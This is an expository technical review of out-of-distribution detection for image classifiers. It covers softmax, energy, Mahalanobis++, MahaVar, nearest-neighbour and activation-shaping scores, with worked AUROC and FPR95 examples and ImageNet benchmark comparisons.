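# Out-of-Distribution Detection for Image Classifiers and Its Link to Uncertainty Estimation

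## How a detector flags unfamiliar images

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than a machine-learning model's training data. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which sort every picture into one of a fixed list of classes. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, gives the example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies, which it should reject instead of labelling as a dish. In a self-driving car, OOD detection would let the system raise an alarm and hand control to the driver when something unfamiliar appears on the road.

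*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler example, in which a network trained to tell cats from dogs receives an image of an aeroplane.

### From pixels to a class name

The network turns the picture, a grid of numbers, into a shorter list of numbers through a series of layers. The list just before the class scores holds the image's *features*. ResNet-18, a common small network, has 512 of them. One more layer combines the features into *logits*, the raw scores for each class, so a cat-or-dog classifier has two. The *softmax* then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive numbers that add up to one and look like probabilities.

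Suppose the classifier gives the aeroplane image a logit of 1 for cat and 4 for dog. The exponentials are about 2.7 and 54.6, so the softmax gives "dog" 95%. The softmax can't answer "neither" for any image, because cat and dog must add up to 100%, and the larger share is therefore always at least 50%. The percentages depend only on the gap between the logits, so logits of −9 and −6 would also give "dog" 95%, even though both are far lower.

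An aeroplane can produce such a gap because training rewarded features that separate cats from dogs, not features that would set an aeroplane apart from both. If the aeroplane happens to share some of the features that distinguish dogs from cats, the classifier confidently labels it a dog. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) adds that the exponential in the softmax grows so fast that a small increase in one logit can change the output substantially. In their experiment, a handwritten-digit classifier given random noise assigned an average probability of 91% to the digit it picked.

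In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019) considered the obvious fix, adding a third class called "none", hopeless for practical purposes. Someone must decide whether "none" covers every possible grid of pixels or only natural photographs, a finite set of examples must represent all of it, and the network must become much more complex to capture that variety. They also point out that the network can't answer "none" because cross-entropy, the usual training loss, treats the classes as mutually exclusive. A network that learns a separate yes-or-no score for each class can at least give every class a low score.

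### What counts as out-of-distribution

An image is *in-distribution* (ID) if it comes from the same source as the training data, and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it comes from a different one. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark suite for the field, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that earlier work had not defined OOD mathematically, and they supplied a definition. Roughly, one distribution is OOD relative to another when almost all of its probability mass lies where the other has practically none, as with photographs of cars relative to a dataset of animals. This definition applies to distributions, but a detector has to guess the source from a single image.

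Researchers disagree about which differences in source should count as out-of-distribution (OOD), and the main distinction is between semantic and covariate shift. In a *semantic shift*, the image shows a class that the classifier never learned, such as the aeroplane, so none of its possible answers is right. In a *covariate shift*, the image looks different but still belongs to a known class, like a blurred photograph of a dog. Yang and colleagues report that most of the field uses "OOD" to mean semantic shift, because people normally want a classifier to cope with blur or a change of style. They allow exceptions for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where a system might reasonably refuse anything that departs from its training data.

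Covariate shift also comes in degrees, with no natural point at which images become OOD. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, by factors of 2, 3 and 4. A classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the original images to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%, respectively.

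*Near-OOD* images resemble the training data closely and *far-OOD* images hardly at all. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier for apes and bears, for which a meerkat is near-OOD and a photograph of a house number is far-OOD. Benchmarks apply the same idea to whole datasets. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues count other collections of everyday objects (bottles, apples) as near, and digits, textures and scenery as far. They could not sort datasets by meaning in this way for ImageNet, whose photographs span 1,000 very diverse categories, so they called a dataset near if detectors did badly on it, which makes the label depend partly on the detectors of the time.

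### Scores, thresholds and two measures

A detector reduces each image to one number, its *detection score*, and compares that number with a *threshold*. Here, a high score means the image looks ID, so the system accepts images at or above the threshold and flags the rest. Some authors, including Zhang and colleagues, reverse the sign so that a high score means the image looks OOD. As an example, suppose the score is the larger of the two softmax probabilities and the detector receives ten hypothetical images, five of them cats and dogs from the test set.

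| Images | Scores, highest first |
|---|---|
| ID: cats and dogs | 0.99, 0.97, 0.96, 0.88, 0.61 |
| OOD: other things | 0.95, 0.72, 0.66, 0.58, 0.51 |

No threshold separates the two rows. The aeroplane scores 0.95, higher than two of the pets, and one badly lit dog scores 0.61, lower than three of the foreign images. Researchers mostly report two measures of this overlap.

The first is the *AUROC*, the area under a curve that plots the share of ID images accepted against the share of OOD images accepted as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image, so we can calculate it by counting pairs. The five ID and five OOD images form 25 pairs. The ID images at 0.99, 0.97 and 0.96 each score higher than all five OOD images, the one at 0.88 scores higher than four, and the one at 0.61 scores higher than two. The ID image therefore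 scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, giving an AUROC of 84%. Random guessing would give 50% and a perfect detector 100%.

*FPR95* is the share of OOD images that the system accepts at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. Accepting four of the five pets would give only 80%, so the threshold has to drop to 0.61 to accept all five. That threshold also accepts three of the five OOD images, so FPR95 is 60%. If better lighting raised the dog's score from 0.61 to 0.90, AUROC would improve modestly, to 92%, while FPR95 would fall to 20%. A few hard ID images can largely determine FPR95, which is one reason two papers can rank the same detectors differently.

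Papers also differ on which class they treat as positive when computing the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate (FPR95), so their results can't always be compared directly. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced an early detector named ODIN, treats ID images as positive, and so does *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). Zhang and colleagues treat OOD images as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID images flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of the OOD ones. For the ten scores in the table, their version gives 40% instead of 60%. The AUROC is the same under both definitions.

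Neither measure depends on how rare OOD images are, but their rarity matters a lot in practice. If one image in a thousand is OOD, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images raises about fifty false alarms for every OOD image, even if the detector's FPR95 is zero. Hendrycks and Gimpel recognized this problem and also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on the proportion of OOD images.

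### What high dimension changes

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space of that many dimensions. Enclosure behaves unintuitively in such a space, which makes it hard to define a familiar image as one inside the region that the training images enclose. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) define this region as the *convex hull* of the training points, the set of all their weighted averages. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. A new image inside the hull counts as interpolation, and one outside counts as extrapolation.

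Balestriero and colleagues start from a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points scattered evenly through a ball. As the dimension d grows, the chance that a new point lands inside the convex hull of the old ones goes to zero unless the number of old points exceeds about 2^(d/2)/d. At d = 100, that is about eleven trillion points, far more than the 1.2 million training images in ImageNet. Photographs do not fill a ball evenly, so they also measured real datasets, and found that the share of test images inside the hull fell exponentially as they kept more pixels. The share also fell quickly when they used learned features instead of pixels. With ten features chosen at random from the 512 in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, 90% of ImageNet test images lay inside the hull, but with twenty only 26% did, and with thirty only 1%. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*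 (2021) reports that every CIFAR-10 test image fell outside the hull even in a 64-dimensional layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objected that these spaces are only nominally high-dimensional. He trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on the 128 features of small classifiers for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10. Four to eight numbers were enough to reconstruct the features without loss of accuracy, and in that compressed space most test images did lie inside the training hull. He also found that how close test images were to individual training points predicted accuracy better than whether they lay inside the hull.

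The objection seems right about how classifiers generalise, at least for small networks, but it is of little help in building a detector. In pixel space, the new cat falls outside the hull along with the aeroplane. In a space of eight numbers derived from features that separate the known classes, the aeroplane may fall inside. Guérin and colleagues conclude that only the training images are unambiguously ID. This conflates being ID with lying inside the hull, since a new photograph from the same source is ID by definition, wherever it falls. They are still right that geometry does not supply the boundary, so whoever builds a test has to choose it. The convention is to treat the test split of the training dataset as ID.

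Image dimension also affects how well detectors work. Shafaei and colleagues ran more than 10,000 experiments in 2019 and found that the methods of that time came closer to random guessing as images became larger and more realistic. That finding is now out of date. Even Li and colleagues, who are severe critics, acknowledge that later detectors sometimes reach reasonable results on benchmarks.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

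People often describe a detector as measuring how unsure the classifier is, but "unsure" can mean several things. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is uncertainty that more data cannot reduce, such as whether a very dark photograph shows a cat or a small dog. *Epistemic uncertainty* is uncertainty about which model is right, and more data would reduce it. A classifier that was never trained on images of a hairless cat breed has a lot of epistemic uncertainty about that breed. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, attribute the growing interest in this distinction to practical uses of machine learning and the safety requirements that come with them.

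The line between epistemic (reducible) and aleatoric (irreducible) uncertainty is not firm. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review that compares physicists' usage with that of machine-learning researchers, locates epistemic uncertainty in the parameters of the trained model. But *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023), written from a statistician's standpoint, argues that which uncertainty is reducible depends heavily on how one defines knowledge. For example, the ambiguity of the dark photograph is irreducible unless someone can go back and retake it with a flash.

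Li and colleagues add *label uncertainty* to OOD detection. This is uncertainty about which known class an image belongs to, and they separate it from uncertainty about whether the image is ID. The dark photograph is ID but has high label uncertainty, while the aeroplane with its 95% "dog" is OOD but has low label uncertainty. Any score built from the class probabilities will therefore wrongly rank the aeroplane as more likely to be ID than the photograph.

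### How one paper became several fields

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 paper (usually cited as 2017) with coining the name "out-of-distribution detection". Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper addressed "two related problems": predicting whether a trained classifier will get a test example wrong, and predicting whether the example comes from a different distribution than the training data. It used the highest softmax probability as the score for both. On CIFAR-10, the score separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 93%, and distinguished CIFAR-10 test images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the figures were 87% and 91%. The probabilities were poor guides when taken at face value, since the CIFAR-10 classifier averaged 80% on the images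 it got wrong, but the score worked because correct answers tended to get even higher values.

In a speech experiment, Hendrycks and Gimpel added street, car and restaurant noise to recordings, and the network's error rate rose only from 29.69% to 30.43%. The softmax score was a weak detector, with an average AUROC of 80% across the noises and a set of Chinese recordings, while an extra module trained to spot distorted input reached 97%. Whether a detector should flag the noisy recordings depends on whether it is meant to find OOD inputs or predict mistakes, since the noise made the recordings OOD but caused few additional mistakes.

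Later work mostly studied either misclassification detection or OOD detection, not both. Hendrycks and Gimpel had reused existing datasets as OOD examples, which made experiments easy to set up because a researcher needs only two sets of images, and which set an image belongs to doesn't depend on the classifier's mistakes. Jaeger and colleagues count four communities that all claim to catch a classifier's failures but test their methods differently. *Misclassification detection* separates right answers from wrong ones, almost always on ordinary test images. *OOD detection* separates known classes from new ones. *Selective classification* lets a model abstain and measures the errors that remain, and *predictive uncertainty quantification* evaluates the probabilities themselves. Jaeger and colleagues found three methods with strong technical similarities that nobody had compared, because they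 came from different communities.

Yang and colleagues describe how research on detecting unusual inputs is also split among separate fields. Open-set recognition, for instance, addresses the same problem as OOD detection, but its benchmarks usually divide one dataset by class, while OOD benchmarks add a second dataset.

### Five views and four disputes

Researchers hold five views on how to detect OOD images. The first is that a trained classifier's logits or features already contain the signal, so a *post-hoc detector*, which computes a score from the finished network without retraining it, is enough. The second is that detection requires modelling the distribution of images itself and flagging those that are improbable under it. The third is that the model must learn from data outside its classes before it can recognise such data. Bayesian researchers hold the fourth view, and expect unfamiliar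 inputs to produce epistemic uncertainty, measured as disagreement among models that fit the training data equally well. The fifth is that a detector should catch the classifier's errors, whatever caused them, instead of OOD images specifically, and that researchers should judge it by the errors left among the images it accepts.

The people who hold these views disagree on four questions. What should a benchmark count as OOD, given that someone has to choose the boundary? Does a detector that performs best on one benchmark also perform best on new data and with new models? Do uncertainty and distance in feature space measure novelty, or only something that often accompanies it? Are the images that a detector flags the ones that the classifier gets wrong?

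## The view that a trained classifier already carries the signal

A classifier computes hundreds or thousands of features, and a score for each class it was trained on, before it predicts a label. The first view of OOD detection is that these values already differ between in-distribution and OOD images, so a post-hoc detector only has to combine them in the right way.

There are strong practical reasons to use a classifier that is already trained. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) points out that the user avoids expensive retraining, keeps the classifier's accuracy, and needs no OOD examples, which nobody has before deployment. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) adds that the best results usually come from models pretrained on very large datasets, some of them private. Most users couldn't repeat that training.

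Retraining has also helped little on large datasets. When Zhang and colleagues compared about 40 methods, those that change the training did better on the small CIFAR images, but on ImageNet the best results for both near-OOD and far-OOD images came from post-hoc scores on a network trained in the ordinary way. Most training methods also lowered accuracy by up to a percentage point, and one cut accuracy on a 200-class version of ImageNet from 86% to 68%.

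Post-hoc detectors vary widely in speed. In Zhang and colleagues' timings, the simplest scores added almost no time to classifying an image, but some of the more elaborate ones made it orders of magnitude slower.

### Scores from the logits

The oldest detector, from Hendrycks and Gimpel, uses the maximum softmax probability. ODIN, which came a year later, makes two changes. It divides every logit by a constant T, called the *temperature*, before applying the softmax. It also changes the pixels slightly to raise the top probability, because this tends to raise it more for ID images. The *maximum logit* detector skips the softmax and uses the largest logit. The *energy score* uses the *log-sum-exp* of the logits, which is the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials.

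These differ, for example, when a three-class classifier gives one image the logits (10, 2, 1) and another the logits (4, −4, −5).

| Detector | Score | Logits (10, 2, 1) | Logits (4, −4, −5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | max_k e^(f_k) / Σ_j e^(f_j) | 0.9995 | 0.9995 |
| ODIN without the nudge, T = 1,000 | max_k e^(f_k/T) / Σ_j e^(f_j/T) | 0.3352 | 0.3352 |
| Maximum logit | max_k f_k | 10 | 4 |
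| Energy (log-sum-exp) | log Σ_j e^(f_j) | 10.0005 | 4.0005 |

The second list of logits is the first with 6 subtracted from every entry. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so both images get the same probabilities at any temperature. Their full ODIN scores might still differ, because the images could respond differently to ODIN's input perturbation. The maximum logit and the energy score also depend on the overall level of the logits, and both rank the first image as much more familiar.

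Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, introduced the energy score and showed exactly what the softmax loses. The logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the maximum logit minus the log-sum-exp. In the example, that is 10 − 10.0005 for one image and 4 − 4.0005 for the other, or −0.0005 both times. Liu and colleagues argue that both quantities tend to be larger for ID images, so subtracting one from the other throws away most of the signal. They give a real pair of images from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. One was a CIFAR-10 test image and the other a photograph of a house number, and their softmax scores were 1.0 and 0.99, while their log-sum-exp values were 11.19 and 7.11. (The name comes from physics, where improbable states have high energy. "Energy" is the log-sum-exp with its sign reversed, so a low log-sum-exp means high energy.)

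One argument that a low log-sum-exp means an image is unfamiliar comes from how the network is trained. For an image of class y, the usual loss is the log-sum-exp of the logits minus the correct logit, f_y. A training step raises the correct logit in proportion to 1 − p_y, where p_y is the probability the network currently gives that class, and lowers each other logit in proportion to its own probability. These changes sum to zero, so an image that starts with logits (0, 0, 0) and a log-sum-exp of 1.1 might end up at (6, −3, −3), with a log-sum-exp of 6. Liu and colleagues conclude that training raises the log-sum-exp of ID data overall. The network never trained on aeroplanes, so an image of one gets a high top logit only to the extent that it shares features with the training images.

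The other argument uses the logits to measure how probable the image itself is. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) gives the derivation. Let the joint probability density of image x and class y be e^(f_y(x)) / Z, where f_y(x) is the logit for class y and Z is a constant that makes the total equal one. Summing over the classes and taking the log gives log p(x) = log Σ_j e^(f_j(x)) − log Z. Z is the same for every image, so ranking images by log-sum-exp also ranks them by density, and a low value indicates an improbable image.

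The algebra is right, but the first step is an assumption. Ordinary training only fits the class probabilities given the image. If a network added 6 to every logit for one image, the implied density of that image would rise about 400-fold, but the training loss would not change. So fitting the training data doesn't establish that the level of the logits tracks density, and that has to be tested by experiment. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the energy score seemed to help. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset and six OOD datasets, it cut the average FPR95 from 51% to 33%, but raised the average AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and AUROC fell on two of the six datasets.

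The maximum logit and the energy score usually agree closely, as they do in the example, but they can differ more when there are many classes. With K classes, the log-sum-exp is at least the maximum logit and at most the maximum logit plus log K. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, log K is about 6.9. An image whose logits are all equally middling gets the full 6.9 added to its maximum logit, even though it resembles no class in particular.

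Some later scores return to the probabilities but use more than the largest one. *GEN* sums p^γ(1 − p)^γ over the M largest probabilities, where γ is a small number such as 0.1. A higher total indicates a less familiar image. The small exponent magnifies differences among tiny probabilities. A runner-up class with a probability of 0.001 contributes about 0.50 and one with 0.0001 about 0.40, although the maximum softmax probability would barely differ between the two cases. *KL matching* compares all the probabilities with a typical set for each class. Both scores would still be identical for the two images in the table.

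### Distances between features

Converting features to logits can discard information. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, for example, reduces 512 features to ten logits. If a classifier trained only on cats and dogs has a combination of features that distinguishes aeroplanes from pets but does not affect the logits, no score computed from the logits can detect that difference. Feature-based detectors therefore measure how far an image's features lie from those of the training images.

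The best-known measure is the *Mahalanobis distance*. Write φ(x) for the list of features of image x. Setting up the detector takes one pass through the training data:

1. For each class c, average the features of its training images. This gives the class mean μ_c.
2. Subtract from each training image's features the mean of its class, and compute from these differences a single covariance matrix Σ for all classes. It records how much each feature varies within a class and which features vary together.
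3. For a new image, compute its squared distance from every class mean, d_c(x) = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c).
4. Take the smallest of these distances and reverse its sign, so that S(x) = −min_c d_c(x).

The matrix Σ⁻¹ rescales each direction by how much the training images normally vary along it. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25 within a class. An image 2 units from the class mean along the first feature is at a squared distance of 4/4 = 1, which is unremarkable. An image 2 units away along the second is at a squared distance of 4/0.25 = 16. The method assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud in feature space and that all the clouds have the same shape.

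*Relative Mahalanobis distance* also fits one Gaussian to all the training features, ignoring the class labels. Its score is the distance to this global Gaussian minus the distance to the nearest class. The reasoning applies mostly to near-OOD images, which resemble the training data in most respects. If an image is unusual in a way unrelated to its class, it will be far from both the global centre and every class mean, and the subtraction removes most of this shared distance. The resulting score measures how much better a specific class fits the image than the training data as a whole does.

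The *nearest-neighbour* detector (KNN) makes no assumption about the shape of the clouds. It stores the features of the training images and scores a new image by its distance to the k-th closest one, so an image with few stored neighbours nearby gets a low score. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) describes the Mahalanobis detector's summary of the training data as compact but rigid, and KNN's as flexible but bulky. For a ResNet-50, which has 2,048 features, the Mahalanobis detector for ImageNet needs about 6 million numbers for its means and covariance, while KNN needs about 2.5 billion to store the features of all 1.2 million training images. Zhang and colleagues also warn that storing training features makes a detector vulnerable to privacy attacks.

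Yahiaoui and colleagues propose an intermediate method. They group the training images of each class into clusters and record the lowest and highest value of each monitored activation in each cluster. A new image's score is the number of its activations that fall outside the ranges of the best-fitting cluster in its predicted class.

*ViM* combines features with logits. It first finds the main directions in which the training features vary, which together make up the *principal subspace*. Any part of a new image's features that lies outside this subspace is a *residual*, and it is usually small for ID images. ViM multiplies the length of the residual by a constant to get a number v on the same scale as the logits, and then treats v as the logit of an extra class meaning "none of these". The softmax share of the extra class is

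e^v / (e^v + Σ_j e^(f_j)).

The aeroplane that the pet classifier called a dog had logits of 1 for cat and 4 for dog. If its residual gives v = 6, the "none" class gets a probability of 88%. Unlike the trained "none" class that Shafaei and colleagues dismissed, this one needs no training images from outside the known classes. Ranking images by their "none" probability gives the same order as ranking them by v minus the log-sum-exp of the logits, so ViM amounts to the energy score with a penalty for features that point in unusual directions.

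Several other detectors are variations on these ideas. *NNGuide* weights the energy score by the image's similarity to its nearest stored neighbours, and *fDBD* measures how far the features lie from the boundaries between classes. *GRAM* detects unusual patterns of features firing together in both shallow and deep layers.

### Why the length of the features matters

For years, the Mahalanobis distance gave the best results on some networks and poor results on others that classified just as well. Müller and Hein start with one such pair. A vision transformer (a network that divides the image into patches and relates them to one another) had 84.5% accuracy on ImageNet. With the Mahalanobis score, its FPR95 was 31% on NINCO, a hand-checked set of near-OOD photographs. Another transformer, SwinV2-B, was more accurate, at 87.1%, but its FPR95 was far worse, at 58%.

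Müller and Hein trace the difference to the length of the feature vectors (the square root of the sum of the squared features). If the features of a class followed a Gaussian distribution in 1,024 dimensions, their lengths would be nearly constant, because so many independent variations average out. Samples that they drew from the Gaussians fitted to SwinV2-B did have tightly clustered lengths, but the lengths of the model's real feature vectors varied much more, both within and between classes. In the transformer that worked well, the real lengths varied roughly as the Gaussian model predicts.

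This matters because the distance depends on length as well as direction. For a feature vector of length r in a fixed direction, the squared distance to a class mean contains a term in r², so a very long vector is far from every class. A short vector is only moderately far from each class mean, and the shared covariance matrix can make that distance count as small because it averages over all the classes, including those whose features are widely spread. Müller and Hein found that images with long features were scored as unfamiliar and images with short features as familiar, whether or not they were ID. Lengthening the features of OOD images improved detection, and shortening them made it worse.

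Many OOD images have fairly short feature vectors in SwinV2-B, so the detector accepts them. For the same reason, it often accepts plain black or single-colour images, which is an embarrassing weakness. These images give the network little to respond to, so they produce small activations and short feature vectors.

The correction, which Müller and Hein call *Mahalanobis++*, is to divide each feature vector by its own length:

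φ̂(x) = φ(x) / ‖φ(x)‖

Scaling feature vectors to length 1 turns both (3, 4) and (6, 8), for example, into (0.6, 0.8), so only their direction counts. The detector scales the training features before computing the means and the covariance, and scales each new image's features before measuring its distance. On SwinV2-B, this reduced FPR95 on NINCO from 58% to 31%. Müller and Hein also ran 17 synthetic noise tests on three networks, counting a test as failed if the detector accepted at least 10% of the images. The detector failed 5, 10 and 14 of the tests on the three networks without scaling, and passed all 17 on each network with it.

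If the shared covariance suited every class equally well, the ID images that the detector wrongly flags would come from all 1,000 classes. On SwinV2-B, they came from 634 classes before the correction and 728 after it, which suggests a better but still imperfect fit.

Müller and Hein then tested 44 ImageNet models on five OOD datasets, and normalising improved the Mahalanobis distance on 41 of them. Two of the three exceptions were vision transformers whose feature lengths weren't erratic, and normalising raised their average FPR95 by nearly three points. That supports the explanation, because a correction for erratic lengths shouldn't help such models. The rise also suggests that length carries some useful information, which normalising removes.

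### Using the distances to all the classes

Mahalanobis++ computes the distance to every class mean and then uses only the smallest. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, noticed that the others are informative too. An ID image tends to be close to one class and about equally far from all the rest. An OOD image tends to be fairly far from every class, with no clear winner, so its distances vary less. Their score adds the variance of the distances across classes:

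S(x) = −min_c d_c(x) + α · Var_c[d_c(x)]

The distances are computed as in Mahalanobis++, and the constant α sets the weight of the new term. Suppose one image has distances of 5, 10, 10 and 10 to four classes, and another has 5, 6, 7 and 6. Mahalanobis++ gives both a score of −5. The variances of their distances are 4.7 and 0.5, so with α = 0.1 the scores become −4.5 and −4.95, and the second image now looks less familiar than the first.

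Kim and Yoon explain the pattern through *neural collapse*, which researchers have observed late in classifier training. The features of each class shrink towards their mean, and the class means spread out until they are equally far apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle for three classes or a regular tetrahedron for four. The features of an ID image then lie near one corner and almost equally far from all the others. Kim and Yoon prove that, under a relaxed version of these conditions, ID images have a higher variance than any OOD image whose features point far enough away from every class mean. Nobody can check in advance that OOD images will meet this last condition, so the proof explains why the score can work but doesn't guarantee that it will.

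The theory predicts that MahaVar should help less on networks with fewer than 999 features, because fitting 1,000 equally spaced corners requires at least 999 dimensions. ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, has only 768 features, while ResNet-50 and Swin-B, another transformer, have enough. MahaVar improved on the AUROC of Mahalanobis++ by 1.2 points on both ResNet-50 and Swin-B, but by only 0.3 on ViT-B. This fits the prediction, though three networks are a small sample.

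The variance is useful only as a supplement, and giving it too much weight hurts detection. By itself it reached an AUROC of 60%, not much above chance. Raising its weight α from 0.05, the best value for ResNet-50, to 0.2 lowered the AUROC on the tuning images from 92.8% to 89.3%.

### Clipping, pruning and rescaling

Another group of detectors uses *activation shaping*, which changes the features before the last layer turns them into logits, and then usually applies the energy score. Activation shaping is based on the observation that networks tend to produce a few extremely large features for an unfamiliar image and a more even pattern for a familiar one. Those few large features can add up to a high logit, like one the network would produce for an image it recognizes.

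*ReAct* clips every feature at a fixed ceiling. *ASH* removes most of the smaller features, and its ASH-S variant also enlarges the remaining ones, multiplying each by e raised to the ratio of the sum of all the features to the sum of the remaining ones. *SCALE* multiplies the features by the same kind of factor but removes none.

In the following example, a class's logit is the sum of four features. ReAct caps each feature at 3, and the other two methods keep only the two largest features.

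| | Familiar image | Unfamiliar image |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 8, 1, 1, 0 |
| Logit without shaping | 10 | 10 |
| Logit after ReAct | 10 | 5 |
| Factor for ASH-S and SCALE | e^(10/6) = 5.3 | e^(10/9) = 3.0 |
| Logit after ASH-S | 31.8 | 27.3 |
| Logit after SCALE | 52.9 | 30.4 |

Without shaping, the two images have the same logit. ReAct separates them by cutting off the spike. ASH-S and SCALE separate them because the familiar image has more of its total outside the two largest features, which gives it a larger scaling factor. ASH-S produces a smaller gap than SCALE because it discards the familiar image's smaller features, which were part of the evidence that it was familiar.

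Removing features can also change which class scores highest, so ASH can lower the classifier's accuracy if the system takes its label from the shaped features. Kim and Yoon note that scaling without pruning avoids this loss. A system can also avoid it by computing the logits twice, once with the original features for the label and once with the shaped features for the detection score.

The approach depends on familiar and unfamiliar images having different patterns of activation, and whether they do depends on the network. In a ResNet the features can't be negative, so "large" and "small" have a clear meaning and values can't cancel in the sums. A transformer's final features can be negative, which probably explains part of ASH's trouble with transformers.

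### Results on ImageNet, and what each detector needs

Most recent comparisons use ImageNet as the ID dataset and five OOD datasets from Zhang and colleagues' suite. Two of these, NINCO and SSB-hard, are near-OOD. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 categories of a larger version of ImageNet. The far-OOD datasets are iNaturalist (wildlife photographs), Textures (surface textures) and OpenImage-O (general photographs).

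The table shows results from three studies, all as percentages. Zhang and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained with the original recipe and averaged AUROC separately over the near and far datasets. Kim and Yoon averaged AUROC over all five datasets and over ResNet-50, Swin-B and ViT-B. Müller and Hein averaged FPR95, where lower is better, over the same five datasets and 44 models.

| Detector | ResNet-50, near / far AUROC (Zhang and colleagues) | Three models, AUROC (Kim and Yoon) | 44 models, FPR95 (Müller and Hein) | Needs besides the network |
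|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 76.0 / 85.2 | 80.8 | 52.7 | Nothing |
| ODIN | 74.8 / 89.5 | – | – | Temperature and size of the nudge |
| Maximum logit | 76.5 / 89.6 | 78.1 | 49.0 | Nothing |
| Energy | 75.9 / 89.5 | 73.6 | 53.0 | Nothing |
| GEN | – | 84.7 | 43.6 | M and γ |
| Mahalanobis | 55.4 / 74.3 | 80.2 | 42.5 | Class means and covariance |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 77.0 / 86.4 | – | 41.8 | The same, plus a global mean and covariance |
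| Nearest neighbours | 71.1 / 90.2 | 83.4 | 48.9 | Stored training features and k |
| ViM | 72.1 / 92.7 | 85.9 | 41.9 | Principal subspace and its size |
| Mahalanobis++ | – | 87.8 | 34.9 | Class means and covariance |
| MahaVar | – | 88.6 | – | Class means, covariance and α |
| ReAct | 77.4 / 93.7 | 82.7 | 51.0 | Clipping ceiling |
| ASH | 78.2 / 95.7 | 45.2 | 90.7 | Share of features to remove |
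| SCALE | – | 74.2 | – | Percentile for the factor |

The energy score has not kept the advantage it had over the softmax on CIFAR-10. It does better than the softmax on far-OOD images with the ResNet-50, but falls seven points behind on average across Kim and Yoon's three models. In Müller and Hein's study, the two averages are almost equal, but results vary widely between networks. With a ConvNeXt-B, the energy score accepts 91% of OOD images and the softmax 61%, while with a vision transformer they accept 34% and 47%. Such variation would be expected if training only loosely determines the overall level of the logits, so that this level carries information about familiarity in some networks and very little in others. GEN's results are consistent with this explanation, since it uses only the softmax probabilities yet beats the energy score by 11 points of AUROC on Kim and Yoon's three models.

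Activation shaping gives the best results in the ResNet-50 column and some of the worst elsewhere. Kim and Yoon report that SCALE and ASH-S were the strongest detectors on their ResNet-50 too, but ASH-S fell to an AUROC of about 23% on both transformers. This is far below chance, so it usually ranked OOD images as more familiar than ID ones. SCALE dropped to 64% on Swin-B and 69% on ViT-B. Krumpl and colleagues found that even among ResNet-50s, ReAct and SCALE do best with the original training recipe and perform inconsistently with newer ones. ReAct is more robust to a change of architecture than SCALE or ASH-S, and it averages nine points higher than the plain energy score in Kim and Yoon's results.

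The corrected Mahalanobis distance has the best record across different networks. It came first on 30 of the 44 models that Müller and Hein tested, and its lowest average FPR95 was 17.7%, on the large transformer EVA02-L. Müller and Hein developed the method themselves, but Kim and Yoon, who proposed a competing method called MahaVar, also found it better than every earlier method they tested. MahaVar's lead over it is small and comes from Kim and Yoon's own experiments. MahaVar lowers FPR95 most on the wildlife photographs, from 22% to 16%, but is very slightly worse on textures.

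Even the best of these averages fall short of reliable detection. On SSB-hard, the harder near-OOD dataset, MahaVar has an AUROC of 73%, compared with 71% for the plain softmax score, and still accepts 76% of the OOD images at the usual threshold. A decade of new scores has therefore raised AUROC by about two points on these three networks for the images that most resemble the training data. Progress on CIFAR-10 looks similarly modest in Kim and Yoon's tests, where the softmax score reaches 89.9% and the best detector, nearest neighbours, reaches 91.8%.

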